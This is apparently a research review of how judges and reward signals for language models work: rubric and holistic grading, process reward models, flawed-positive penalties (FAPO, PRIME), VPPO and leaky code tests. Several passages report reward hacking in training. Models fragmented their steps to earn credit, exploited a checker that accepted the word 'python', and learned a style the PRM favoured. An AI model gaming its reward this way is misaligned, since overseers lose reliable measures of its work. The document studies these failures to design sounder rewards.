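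They also prove that averaging scores on a coarse scale can reverse a preference, even when the person rates consistently. Their proof concerns averages over many texts, but the same arithmetic applies to criteria. Suppose a reader's true scores are 2.9 for accuracy and 3.0 for clarity for response A, and 2.1 and 3.1 for response B. A has the higher total, 5.9 to 5.2. If the reader has to give whole numbers and rounds up, A gets 3 and 3 while B gets 3 and 4, so B has the higher total, 7 to 6.

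Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had 90 people read stories by human writers and by four sizes of GPT-3, rate each story from 1 to 5, and estimate the chance that one writer was better than another. They expected five results: each larger model would beat the next smaller one, human writers would beat the smallest model, and human writers would tie with the largest. The direct estimates produced all five results, while the average ratings produced only two. This is indirect evidence about rubrics, because the ratings were averaged over stories, not over criteria. It also relies on the assumption that readers prefer larger models.

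### Missing answers and false answers

The lawyers' rubrics listed what a good answer should contain. Another kind of part-level judgment starts from the response, splits it into claims and checks each one. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared this method with judging the whole answer. Four language models each read a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, then labeled the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported.

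The questions came from three datasets, with 400 candidate answers each. Half of the candidates were exact copies of the reference, so the differences in results came from the other half. In ASQA, where questions are ambiguous and have several right answers, the candidates in this other half gave half of the right answers. In QAMPARI, where the right answer is a long list, they gave half of the list. The correct label in both cases was "partially supported". In TruthfulQA, they stated common misconceptions, and the correct label was "unsupported".

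Zhang also tested a third method, with three of the four models, in which the judge splits up the reference and checks whether the candidate covers each of its claims. The table gives the range of accuracy across models:

| Dataset | Check each claim in the answer | Judge the whole answer | Check each claim in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (half missing) | 55.0–77.8% | 69.8–85.0% | 86.8–97.5% |
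| QAMPARI (half missing) | 92.8–97.5% | 99.3–99.8% | 99.5–99.8% |
| TruthfulQA (false) | 96.3–97.8% | 93.0–97.0% | 95.5–98.5% |

Every model did better on ASQA and QAMPARI when it judged the whole answer than when it checked the answer's claims. On TruthfulQA, every model did better when it checked the claims, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four.

The datasets differ in whether the fault is in what an answer says or what it leaves out. A judge who checks claims will encounter a misconception, but an omission, as in the paracetamol example, leaves no claim to check. GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers when it checked the answer's claims, compared with 46.5% when it judged the whole answer and 87% when it checked the reference's claims. In a smaller test with two of the models, adding an instruction to consider completeness when checking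 claims didn't close the gap.

Part-level judgment was therefore the best method on ASQA, but only when the parts came from the reference. This result depends on what "supported" means. Zhang personally labelled 60 of the answers and called nine of the incomplete ASQA answers supported, because everything in them was true. One gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment but left out when Congress passed it. Under these looser labels, checking the answer's claims came first for all three models and checking the reference's claims came last, though only a few answers separated them. These are one person's labels on a small sample, but they show that the ranking can depend on whether the user wants a complete answer or merely a true one.

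### The case against whole judgments

Overall judgments can give too little weight to faults that take effort to find. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had one group of people rate 900 outputs from 1 to 5 for overall quality and another group mark the same outputs for ten kinds of error. They then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less.

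The people may still have cared about facts. They may not have noticed the errors, and the error marks were noisy, which tends to shrink an estimated effect. Agreement between annotators was 0.64 for factual errors, compared with 0.94 for refusals. Either way, training a model on the overall scores would have discouraged factual errors only weakly.

Hosking and colleagues had models write in a confident or a cautious style, then carefully checked 300 outputs themselves. The paid annotators had missed some factual errors overall, and they missed more in the confident outputs. Confidence also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68.

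Those results are from 2023, and today's models write differently, but later studies have found similar effects in model judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues took pairs of responses and had a model rewrite the losing one to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Four open-weight model judges then changed their preference in about 35% of the pairs. When the same judges scored each response separately from 1 to 7, the order changed in only 9%.

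In another test, both responses followed their formatting instructions equally well. Judges gave them equal scores 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in a direct comparison only 2% to 7% of the time. Being asked to choose seems to push judges towards irrelevant differences when there are no relevant ones. This is evidence only against direct comparisons, since a single score from 1 to 7 is a whole-output judgment too. It also complicates the JudgmentBench result, because its comparisons of whole answers allowed no ties.

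Ratings and comparisons conflict among people as well. Bansal and colleagues found that the two methods gave different verdicts on 59% of 500 pairs that people judged both ways. Most of those cases involved a tie under one method and a winner under the other. People chose opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both methods produced a winner. Some of that is ordinary disagreement between annotators, since a fourth annotator matched the majority of three others on only 62.7% of rankings. Still, people's overall judgment of a response depends partly on whether they are asked to rate it or compare it with another.

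Individual experts can be unreliable too. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grade had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. In a German study, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 practice exams. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by an average of 6.5 points on an 18-point scale.

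A model's overall judgment may differ from a person's. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, compared 13 automatic judges with programmers' choices between two AI outputs. They counted only verdicts that stayed the same when the two outputs swapped places. The best judge matched the programmers 56% of the time on code edits, 67% in chat and 68% on code completion, where guessing would give 50%. In chat, the judges preferred longer explanations, while the programmers preferred shorter ones. Replacing human preferences with a model's therefore changes what training rewards, even though both are whole-output judgments.

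### Formulas against experts

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied a closely related question by comparing experts' predictions with those of formulas. Both use the same information about a person, such as test scores and interview ratings. The expert forms an overall judgment, the formula combines the parts in a fixed way, and the researchers later check which prediction was more accurate.

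Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, combined 136 studies of health and behaviour that compared predictions by formulas and by experts. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) found a larger gap in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*. For job performance, the correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.44 for formulas and 0.28 for experts.

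The usual explanation is consistency. A formula gives an applicant's test score the same weight every time, while an expert may give it more weight on Monday than on Friday, or let one vivid detail in an interview outweigh everything else. An expert sometimes knows something important that the formula leaves out, but also sees many exceptions that aren't real.

This seems to contradict the JudgmentBench result, but the two comparisons used weights that were set differently. Researchers fitted many of the psychologists' formulas to past outcomes, so each test score was weighted by how well it had predicted them. A rubric's author normally sets the points without data on the outcomes of earlier responses, so the points may be wrong, and applying them consistently would then repeat the error.

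A developer could also fit a rubric's weights to data, such as people's overall preferences. The resulting formula would be more consistent than those people, but it would share their blind spots. If annotators tend to overlook factual errors, the formula will give those errors little weight. Fitting the weights to a later outcome avoids this problem, but nobody records one for most chatbot responses.

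### The halo effect

Because of the halo effect, an overall impression influences the scores for individual qualities. The scores for parts and the judgment of the whole are therefore often not separate pieces of evidence, although this comparison has so far treated them that way. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after noticing that army officers' ratings of their men on supposedly separate traits, such as intelligence and physique, were too closely related to be believable.

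Some of the pairs in Hosking and colleagues' study included an output that the model had written for a different prompt. Such an output deserves a low mark for relevance, but the mismatch doesn't make its facts less accurate. Annotators had instructions to judge facts independently of the prompt, but they still marked these outputs as having more factual errors and contradictions. They had probably decided that the response was bad, which made it easier to believe that it contained errors.

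The halo effect, in which a reader's overall impression shifts their scores for individual parts, can hide a disagreement between part-level and overall judgments. Suppose a reader would give response A 8 overall and response B 4, but a careful check would give A 5 for accuracy and B 7. If the reader's accuracy scores fall halfway between the careful scores and the overall scores, A gets 6.5 and B gets 5.5. The accuracy scores now favor A, as the overall scores do, so the real conflict doesn't appear in the data. Close agreement between part scores and overall scores is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

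Model judges show the halo effect too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured it in models and trained human raters by how closely a rater's scores for different qualities moved together after accounting for the essay's overall quality and the rater's harshness. When both groups scored the same essays under the same scheme, no model showed a stronger halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. On one set of essays, the median for the models was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two people. An initial comparison had suggested a stronger halo in models, but it used different essays and scoring schemes for the two groups.

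When six of the cheaper models scored each quality in a separate call instead of all at once, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Repeating the same call and averaging the results made the scores more stable but not more accurate, because every repetition contained the same bias.

### Matching the judgment to the task

Answer keys make it possible to test both kinds of judgment in mathematics, and experiments by Lightman and colleagues favour step scores. People who want a correct proof also want every step to be right.

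For factual questions, the evidence favours checking claims one by one, since overall ratings give errors little weight and a confident tone hides them. If the answer must also be complete, someone needs to list what it should contain and separately check the answer against that list. Doing both checks at once may not work as well. On ASQA, Zhang's judge that split up both the answer and the reference in a single call was 7.5 to 13 percentage points less accurate than the judge that only checked the reference.

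For open-ended professional work, comparisons of whole responses have matched what people want better than part-level judgments have, especially when several people judge each pair. The evidence is moderate at best, because JudgmentBench covers one profession in one country and much of the advantage was associated with response length. Comparisons should therefore include pairs in which the better response is shorter. Whether rubric totals make good rewards is a separate question, because a model in training can learn to write for the rubric.

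If people have recorded what happened after many similar decisions, a formula fitted to those outcomes will probably beat an expert's overall impression. Hiring and admissions sometimes meet this condition, but ordinary chatbot conversations rarely do.

Some tasks call for reasons as well as a verdict. Nagl accepts that comparisons ranked the legal answers more accurately, but still recommends rubrics for grading exams because a student or a court can check and dispute each criterion. German law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade, and a record of which comparisons an answer lost doesn't provide them.

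## What if the answer is right but a step is wrong?

An outcome reward gives a solution that reaches the right answer despite a wrong step as much credit as a sound one. It also gives a solution that goes wrong only in its last line as little credit as one that is nonsense from the start. Developers can use a judge of individual steps to change the reward in either case, but the result then depends on how often that judge is right.

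### How common are flawed positives?

They become more common as problems get harder. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected solutions to mathematics problems from 12 open-weight models and had experts look for the first error in each one. Many of the solutions with a right final answer contained an error:

| Problem set | Level | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|
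| GSM8K | Grade school | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% |

These models are from 2024 and earlier, and stronger ones probably make fewer errors on the same problems. But the pattern also appears in newer models and in other subjects. For *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had people check responses from a mix of more recent models to 2,500 problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They found that 16.98% of the responses reached the right answer through a flawed derivation. In their example, a response calculates a circle's area with the formula for its circumference, $2\pi r$, and gets the correct answer, $4\pi$, only because the radius is 2.

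### Lowering the reward for flawed positives

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how flawed positives affect a model during training. They used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to judge steps, and it found flaws in 20% to 40% of the right answers from three models. Ding and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an outcome reward. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of flawed positives stayed near 30%.

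They argue that flawed positives help early in training and hurt later. A model that can't yet solve a problem soundly may still reach the answer by a shortcut, and rewarding the shortcut gives it something to learn from. Once it can solve the problem properly, the same reward encourages it to keep using the shortcut. In one trial, they gave flawed positives the same reward as wrong answers throughout training. The model improved more slowly at first but ended up more accurate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

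Their other evidence for the early benefit is weaker. They sorted problems by how often a model solved them, treated the rarely solved ones as "early" and the often solved ones as "late", and found more flawed positives among the early ones. This shows that flawed positives are more common on hard problems, but not that they help a model learn.

The method they built on this idea, Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization (FAPO), changes only the reward:

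$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{right answer, sound steps} \\ 1-\lambda & \text{right answer, flawed step} \\ -1 & \text{wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

The penalty $\lambda$ is 1 by default, so a flawed positive gets 0. Whether 0 is a good or a bad reward depends on the other responses to the same prompt, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Here are two groups of eight responses, each with two flawed positives:

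| | 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Advantage of sound responses | +2.12 | +0.90 |
| Advantage of flawed positives | +0.71 | −0.30 |
| Advantage of wrong responses | −0.71 | −1.51 |

In the first group, training makes the flawed positives more likely, and in the second it makes them less likely. The mean is the number of sound responses minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group size. Training therefore starts to discourage flawed positives exactly when sound responses outnumber wrong ones, however many flawed positives there are. For other penalties, the switch comes when the ratio of sound to wrong responses passes $2/\lambda - 1$. The switch needs no schedule and comes at different times for different problems, so training can still reinforce shortcuts on a hard problem while discouraging them on an easy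 one.

Qwen3-32B was too slow to check every response in training, so Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on its labels. The judge earned 1 point for correctly deciding whether a solution was flawed and lost 1 point for getting it wrong. When it correctly called a solution flawed, it lost up to one point depending on how far its chosen step was from the labelled error. Without that deduction, it could have earned the full point on a flawed solution by guessing "flawed" without finding the error.

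FAPO improved a 32-billion-parameter model on all six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Outcome reward | FAPO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9 | 42.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5 | 33.5 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 85.0 | 91.6 |
| MATH | 72.8 | 74.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 28.6 | 33.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 51.0 | 53.1 |
| Average | 51.0 | 54.8 |

Flawed positives fell from 15.5% to 7.1% of right answers on AIME 2024 and from 10.9% to 1.7% on AIME 2025, but only from 45.7% to 42.0% on GPQA-Diamond, where the questions are multiple-choice and guessing is easier. Qwen3-32B produced both these figures and the labels used for the penalty, so the trained model may partly have learned to make errors that Qwen3-32B overlooks. People also checked 60 right answers from each model and found 15 flawed ones under the outcome reward and 9 under FAPO. This also suggests a decrease, but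 the sample is small.

The default penalty may be too mild. Ding and colleagues tried several rewards for flawed positives with a 7-billion-parameter model. The model scored 32.1 with a reward of 1, which means no penalty, 34.6 with a reward of 1/3, 36.8 with 0, and 39.6 with −1/3.

Wang and colleagues went further and gave flawed positives no reward. A response earned 1 if its answer was right and a judge found its derivation sound, and 0 otherwise. The judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. As a baseline, they trained the same models with the same judge checking only the final answer. Requiring a sound derivation as well raised the average score over seven benchmarks from 37.12% to 41.70% for an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 43.15% to 47.07% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

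The larger model improved on six of the seven benchmarks, but it fell from 41.26% to 31.60% on SuperGPQA, the broadest of them, which covers hundreds of graduate subjects. The smaller model improved on the same test, but the larger model's drop is large enough to suggest that requiring sound steps may not help everywhere.

FAPO and PRIME both suggest that flawed positives should earn less than sound solutions. They don't settle how much less, because they used different models, training data, judges and reinforcement learning algorithms.

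### Crediting the sound start of a wrong answer

The opposite mismatch is a wrong answer that follows some sound steps. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, used a PRM to find the first error in each of 3,000 wrong responses from training. In 88% of them, at least one sound step came before the error, and on average these steps made up 34% of the total.

To see whether these beginnings were worth keeping, they took a model's wrong responses to the 30 problems of AIME 2025, cut each one off before its first error, and had the model continue from there 32 times. On eight problems, at least one continuation succeeded even though all 32 of the model's original attempts had failed. This comparison favors the continuations because the model could get many more tries at each problem. A problem with 32 failed attempts can supply up to 32 beginnings, and so up to 1,024 continuations.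 With that many attempts from scratch, the model might have solved some of these problems too.

Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), rewards the part of a wrong response before the first error. A PRM scores each step, and the first score below 0.8 marks the error. Each token then gets a value:

$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{response } i \text{ has the right answer} \\ \alpha & \text{wrong answer, token } t \text{ in the credited part} \\ 0 & \text{wrong answer, token } t \text{ after it} \end{cases}$$

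Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. They average the values within each response, take the mean of those averages over the group, and subtract it from every token's value to get the advantage. Suppose a group has four responses and the credited part makes up 40% of each wrong one. A wrong response then averages $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, and the advantages are:

| Right answers in the group | Right responses | Credited part of wrong ones | Rest of wrong ones |
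|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | – | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| 1 of 4 | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| 2 of 4 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

When no answer in the group is right, GRPO on an outcome reward would get no training signal from the group, but VPPO still reinforces the good beginnings and discourages what followed them. When two answers are right, the credited part gets a slightly negative value. Liu and colleagues found that raising such negative values to zero works better for more capable models, so that training never discourages steps the PRM rates as sound.

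VPPO also helps when a right and a wrong response begin with the same steps. An outcome reward makes those steps more likely because of the right response and less likely because of the wrong one. VPPO removes most of that conflict and penalizes the step where the wrong response went wrong.

Liu and colleagues consider an idealized setting in which a solution has $H$ steps and correct paths are rare. Ignoring logarithmic factors, learning from outcomes alone takes at least on the order of $2^H/H$ samples, while learning with credit for good beginnings takes at most on the order of $H$. This is because a model rewarded only for outcomes has to get every step right by luck before it learns anything, while credit for beginnings lets it learn one step at a time.

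The measured gains are much smaller. Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, three models with 4 or 8 billion parameters scored 35.4%, 38.0% and 44.8% after VPPO, compared with 33.7%, 36.6% and 42.9% after GRPO. The difference was larger with many attempts at each problem. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 59.9% of AIME problems within 128 attempts after VPPO and 53.3% after GRPO. Liu and colleagues expect this, because VPPO preserves promising approaches that happened to fail, whereas GRPO concentrates on the few that succeeded.

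The first version of VPPO led to reward hacking. The PRM used the steps as the model had labelled them ("Step 1", "Step 2" and so on). By splitting a long step containing a mistake into many short ones, the model could move most of its text ahead of the first error and earn credit for it, so its solutions grew longer and more fragmented. Liu and colleagues largely stopped this by giving no credit to the text just before the error, over a length equal to that of the problem statement.

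Ding and colleagues saw the reverse when they rewarded the proportion of steps before the first error. The model wrote down only the steps it was confident about. Any reward that counts steps gives a model an incentive to divide its work into more or fewer steps, depending on the formula.

### What happens to a reversal?

We can compare the methods using the two responses to the coin puzzle. One bases its deductions on a meaningless weighing but correctly answers "two". The other describes a valid procedure but miscounts the weighings.

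| Method | Baseless but right | Sound until the miscount |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 1 | 0 |
| FAPO | 0 | −1 |
| PRIME | 0 | 0 |
| VPPO | 1 | 0.5 for most of the part before the miscount, 0 for the rest |

The second response has better steps, but none of these rewards puts it ahead of the first. PRIME gives them equal rewards. Without FAPO's penalty, the baseless response would get 1 and the other −1, and the penalty reduces that gap from 2 to 1. It also puts the baseless response behind any sound solution with the right answer. VPPO uses the PRM only on wrong answers, so it reinforces the second response's good procedure but also every token of the first response's baseless weighing. A developer could combine the methods or filter mismatched responses out of the training data.

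One reason to let the final answer outweigh the steps is that an answer key is usually more reliable than a judge of steps. FAPO and VPPO both limit the damage a bad judge can do. If FAPO's judge wrongly flags a sound solution, the solution still gets a higher reward than a wrong answer.

### How reliable are step judges?

ProcessBench is a standard test of finding wrong steps. For each of its 3,400 solutions, a judge must identify the first wrong step or decide that there is none. Labels stop at the first error because it is debatable whether later steps count as correct. If step 3 wrongly finds that $x = 2$, step 4 may do valid algebra on the wrong number.

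Even experts found the task difficult. Zheng and colleagues hired people with doctoral-level mathematics and showed them reference answers. Three experts checked each solution, and up to two more were added until three agreed. About 30% of the solutions were discarded. The first three experts had agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that were kept. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the cases that are hardest to judge, so a judge probably scores higher on it than it would on everything a model writes.

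Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, used ProcessBench in their comparison of step labels. The average F1 scores hide two opposite kinds of failure, which show up in separate figures for flawed and sound solutions:

| Source of step labels | GSM8K: first error found | GSM8K: sound solution accepted | Omni-MATH: first error found | Omni-MATH: sound solution accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
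| People | 53.1% | 95.3% | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Language model as judge | 44.0% | 99.0% | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 62.3% | 91.2% | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 46.4% | 95.9% | 4.0% | 95.0% |

On the Olympiad problems, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data accepted nearly every solution, so it would have left almost every flawed positive with full reward. The one trained on the Qwen team's own Monte Carlo labels wrongly flagged errors in almost half of the sound solutions, so a penalty based on its verdicts would often have punished good work. The PRM trained on human labels did best of the four, but it still missed or misplaced the first error in 70% of flawed solutions.

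Judges improved a good deal within the following year. The best PRM in the table had an average F1 score of 56.5 on ProcessBench. Ding and colleagues report scores of 70.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (the PRM that VPPO uses), 82.0 for Qwen3-32B and 83.3 for FAPO's small judge.

A judge can also flag solutions that are sound. Ding and colleagues tested judges on ProcessBench solutions with right answers, asking them to pick out the ones with flawed reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught 97.9% of the flawed solutions, but 31% of the solutions it flagged were sound. It often flagged trivial faults, such as a fraction left unsimplified. FAPO's judge, trained from the same model, caught 91.4% of the flawed solutions, and only 12.5% of those it flagged were sound. Using it instead of the original model also gave better results in reinforcement learning.

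Whether a step counts as wrong depends partly on the standard applied. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error, but people disagree about how much a solution needs to spell out. Wang and colleagues told their judges to presume a derivation correct unless it contained a fundamental error, such as a false fact or an invalid deduction. That instruction should reduce complaints about trivial faults, but it should also let more real faults through.

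GPT-OSS-120B, the judge that Wang and colleagues used for training, recognized only 45.92% of the flawed positives in their benchmark, the highest share among the eight judges they compared. It would probably recognize more in ordinary responses, because they built the benchmark from cases where this same model gave inconsistent verdicts over eight tries. Even so, using it as the judge improved training. More accurate judges produced better models, and across five judges, accuracy on the benchmark explained more than 90% of the variation in how well the trained models did. But five is a small sample, and the most accurate judges were also the most capable in general, so it's hard to know how much of this relationship comes from spotting flawed steps.

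A fixed benchmark can't show how reliable a judge will be when a model is trained against it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the scores of a process reward model (PRM) and then rephrased its responses. Rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward. Much of what the model had learned was therefore a style that the PRM scored highly.

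### Labels taken from later success

The Monte Carlo labels in the table did badly for a reason that matters especially for flawed positives. They depend only on the final answers, $a_1$ to $a_K$, of $K$ continuations from a step. With $a^*$ as the correct answer, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* gives the two usual formulas:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*] \qquad\qquad \hat{y}_{\text{hard}} = \max_{k}\, \mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*]$$

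The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose a sound step in a hard problem leads to the right answer in one of eight continuations. Its soft label is 0.125 and its hard label is 1. If another step is just a correct guess at the answer, and all eight continuations repeat that answer, both of its labels are 1.

Both formulas label a step using whole-output judgments of its continuations, without checking the step itself. If those continuations include flawed positives, the PRM learns to approve the steps it's supposed to catch. A developer who then uses this PRM to correct an outcome reward is partly correcting it with the same kind of judgment the reward is based on.

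Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in existing PRMs. A large share of the lowest scores fell on the last step, which states the answer. A PRM that judged steps would give its lowest score wherever the reasoning went wrong. They concluded that these PRMs had shifted towards judging outcomes. The usual test, picking solutions with right answers, had encouraged this shift.

Filtering the Monte Carlo labels with a language model's judgments also made hard labels clearly better than soft ones, whereas the two had given similar results before. This makes sense if a step is either valid or not, since a soft label also measures how hard the rest of the problem is.

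Automatically generated labels remain a problem. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low F1 on ProcessBench for a PRM trained on them, and its best overall result came from a Qwen PRM with large-scale step supervision. Even among human labels there are mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, the dataset from Lightman and colleagues, are wrong.

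### When the verdict on the result is wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that the final answer is graded correctly, but automatic checkers make mistakes that look just like mismatches. For example, a broken program that passes its tests looks like a flawed positive, but its result is also wrong.

Whether a checker tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones depends on the kind of checker. Gupta and Joshi found that programs that compare answers with a key seldom accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. In mathematics, these programs accepted 86% to 93% of right answers on average, and in one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Test suites for code mostly err by accepting wrong programs, since a few tests can't cover everything a program might do.

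Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such tests affect training. MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, has about three tests per task, and a later project called MBPP+ added about 105 more. Zhang used GRPO to train copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 tasks. The only difference was that some copies were rewarded for passing the original tests and the others for passing the extra ones.

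The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward, but on tasks outside the training set, the models trained on the extra tests did only 0.20 points better (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). The weak original tests made training look more successful than it was but did little measurable harm to the model.

Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only 47.57% were actually wrong, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. In the other cases, the extra tests had rejected correct code, used invalid inputs, required an arbitrary convention or timed out. Stricter tests are therefore imperfect too, and counting all 2,821 programs as wrong would have roughly doubled the estimated number of wrong ones.

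Rewarding wrong programs did so little damage because the untrained model already wrote programs with the same errors, and their share of the rewarded programs didn't grow over 400 training steps. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no growth either, though for one of them the test could have missed a moderate rise. When right and wrong programs pass in the same group, they get the same advantage, so training doesn't favor the wrong ones. The model also had no single trick to learn. On the task that produced the most wrong programs, the 55 that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different.

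This fits the main conclusion of Gupta and Joshi's review that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find an error and trigger it repeatedly. They describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python". After training, the model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was accurate.

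It may also explain why correcting for flawed steps improved scores by about four points in FAPO and PRIME, while better tests barely improved Zhang's model. Guessing and skipping steps work on many problems, so a model can learn them as habits, whereas a wrong program that passes three weak tests usually helps on only one task. But Zhang's models were also far smaller and their tasks shorter, and a more capable model might learn a way to exploit weak tests that works across tasks.

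Developers can look for weak tests before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts were a good predictor of where training would later reward faulty programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Fixing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the disputed rewards, although for some of those tasks the extra tests are the ones that need fixing.

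## How can step scores be added to a final-result reward?

The simplest way to combine the two judgments is to add a response's outcome reward to the sum of its step scores, multiplied by a weight $w$. Suppose one response takes 50 steps, which a PRM scores at 0.9 each, and reaches a wrong answer. Another takes five steps, scored at 0.8 each, and reaches the right one. The step scores sum to 45 and 4, so if the outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the totals are $45w$ and $1 + 4w$. The response with the wrong answer has the higher total whenever $41w > 1$, or $w$ is above about 0.024.

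Averaging the step scores removes this bonus for length. The totals become $0.9w$ and $1 + 0.8w$, and the wrong answer wins only if $w$ is above 10. Ye and colleagues tested such a blend with a weight of 0.8. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it averaged 47.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.9% after training on the outcome reward alone. Its responses grew longer and more repetitive, because extra steps that the PRM scored highly raised the average.

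At that weight, a wrong answer can't outscore a right one, but it can still outscore other wrong answers, which may be enough to give it a positive advantage if most of the group is wrong. A smaller weight doesn't fully solve this, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When every answer in a group is wrong, $w$ cancels out and the advantages depend only on the step scores.

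### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Reinforcement learning researchers faced this problem long before language models. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of extra reward that never changes which policy, or way of choosing actions, is best. Their method, potential-based reward shaping, gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the steps written so far. The bonus for moving from one state to the next is

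$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, the bonuses over a response of $T$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If every finished response has a potential of 0, the total bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the prompt. All responses to a prompt then get the same total bonus, which changes neither their order nor the best policy.

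Suppose the potential is the estimated chance of reaching the right answer, and each step's bonus is the change in potential. The potential starts at 0.5, rises to 0.7 after the first step, falls to 0.3 after the second, and is set to 0 when the third step finishes the response. The bonuses are +0.2, −0.4 and −0.3, which add up to −0.5. A response padded with 49 useless steps that leave the potential at 0.5 gets 0 for each of them and −0.5 for the last step. Its total is also −0.5, so it gains nothing from the padding.

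With ordinary step-correctness scores, by contrast, a correct step earns about 0.9 whether or not it brings the solution closer to an answer, and nothing later subtracts that 0.9. That is why the two responses in the first example could have totals of 45 and 4.

The guarantee also limits shaping. Shaping can speed up learning by showing which steps helped, but a flawed positive still gets the same total reward as a sound solution with the same answer. A developer who wants training to prefer the sound solution, for the reasons given in the last section, has to change which responses score best, which means giving up the guarantee.

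### Are step labels needed at all?

A model can in principle learn step rewards from results alone. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study a dataset of $N$ past responses that records only the total reward $R$ of each. They fit a step-reward model whose predictions for the steps of a response add up to roughly the right total:

$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{\text{responses}} \left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R\right)^2$$

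$H$ is the number of steps, $a_h$ is the step taken in state $s_h$, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of candidate reward models that includes the true one. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, using $\hat{r}$ to estimate the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ gives an error of at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

$C$ measures how well the data covers what $\pi$ does. It is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes some step in some state and how often the policy that produced the data did. A more obvious argument would use the ratio between the probabilities of whole responses, which can be exponentially larger. Under this bound, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many responses for the same accuracy, a large but not prohibitive increase. Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of step labels in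 practice probably comes from weaknesses in the training algorithms.

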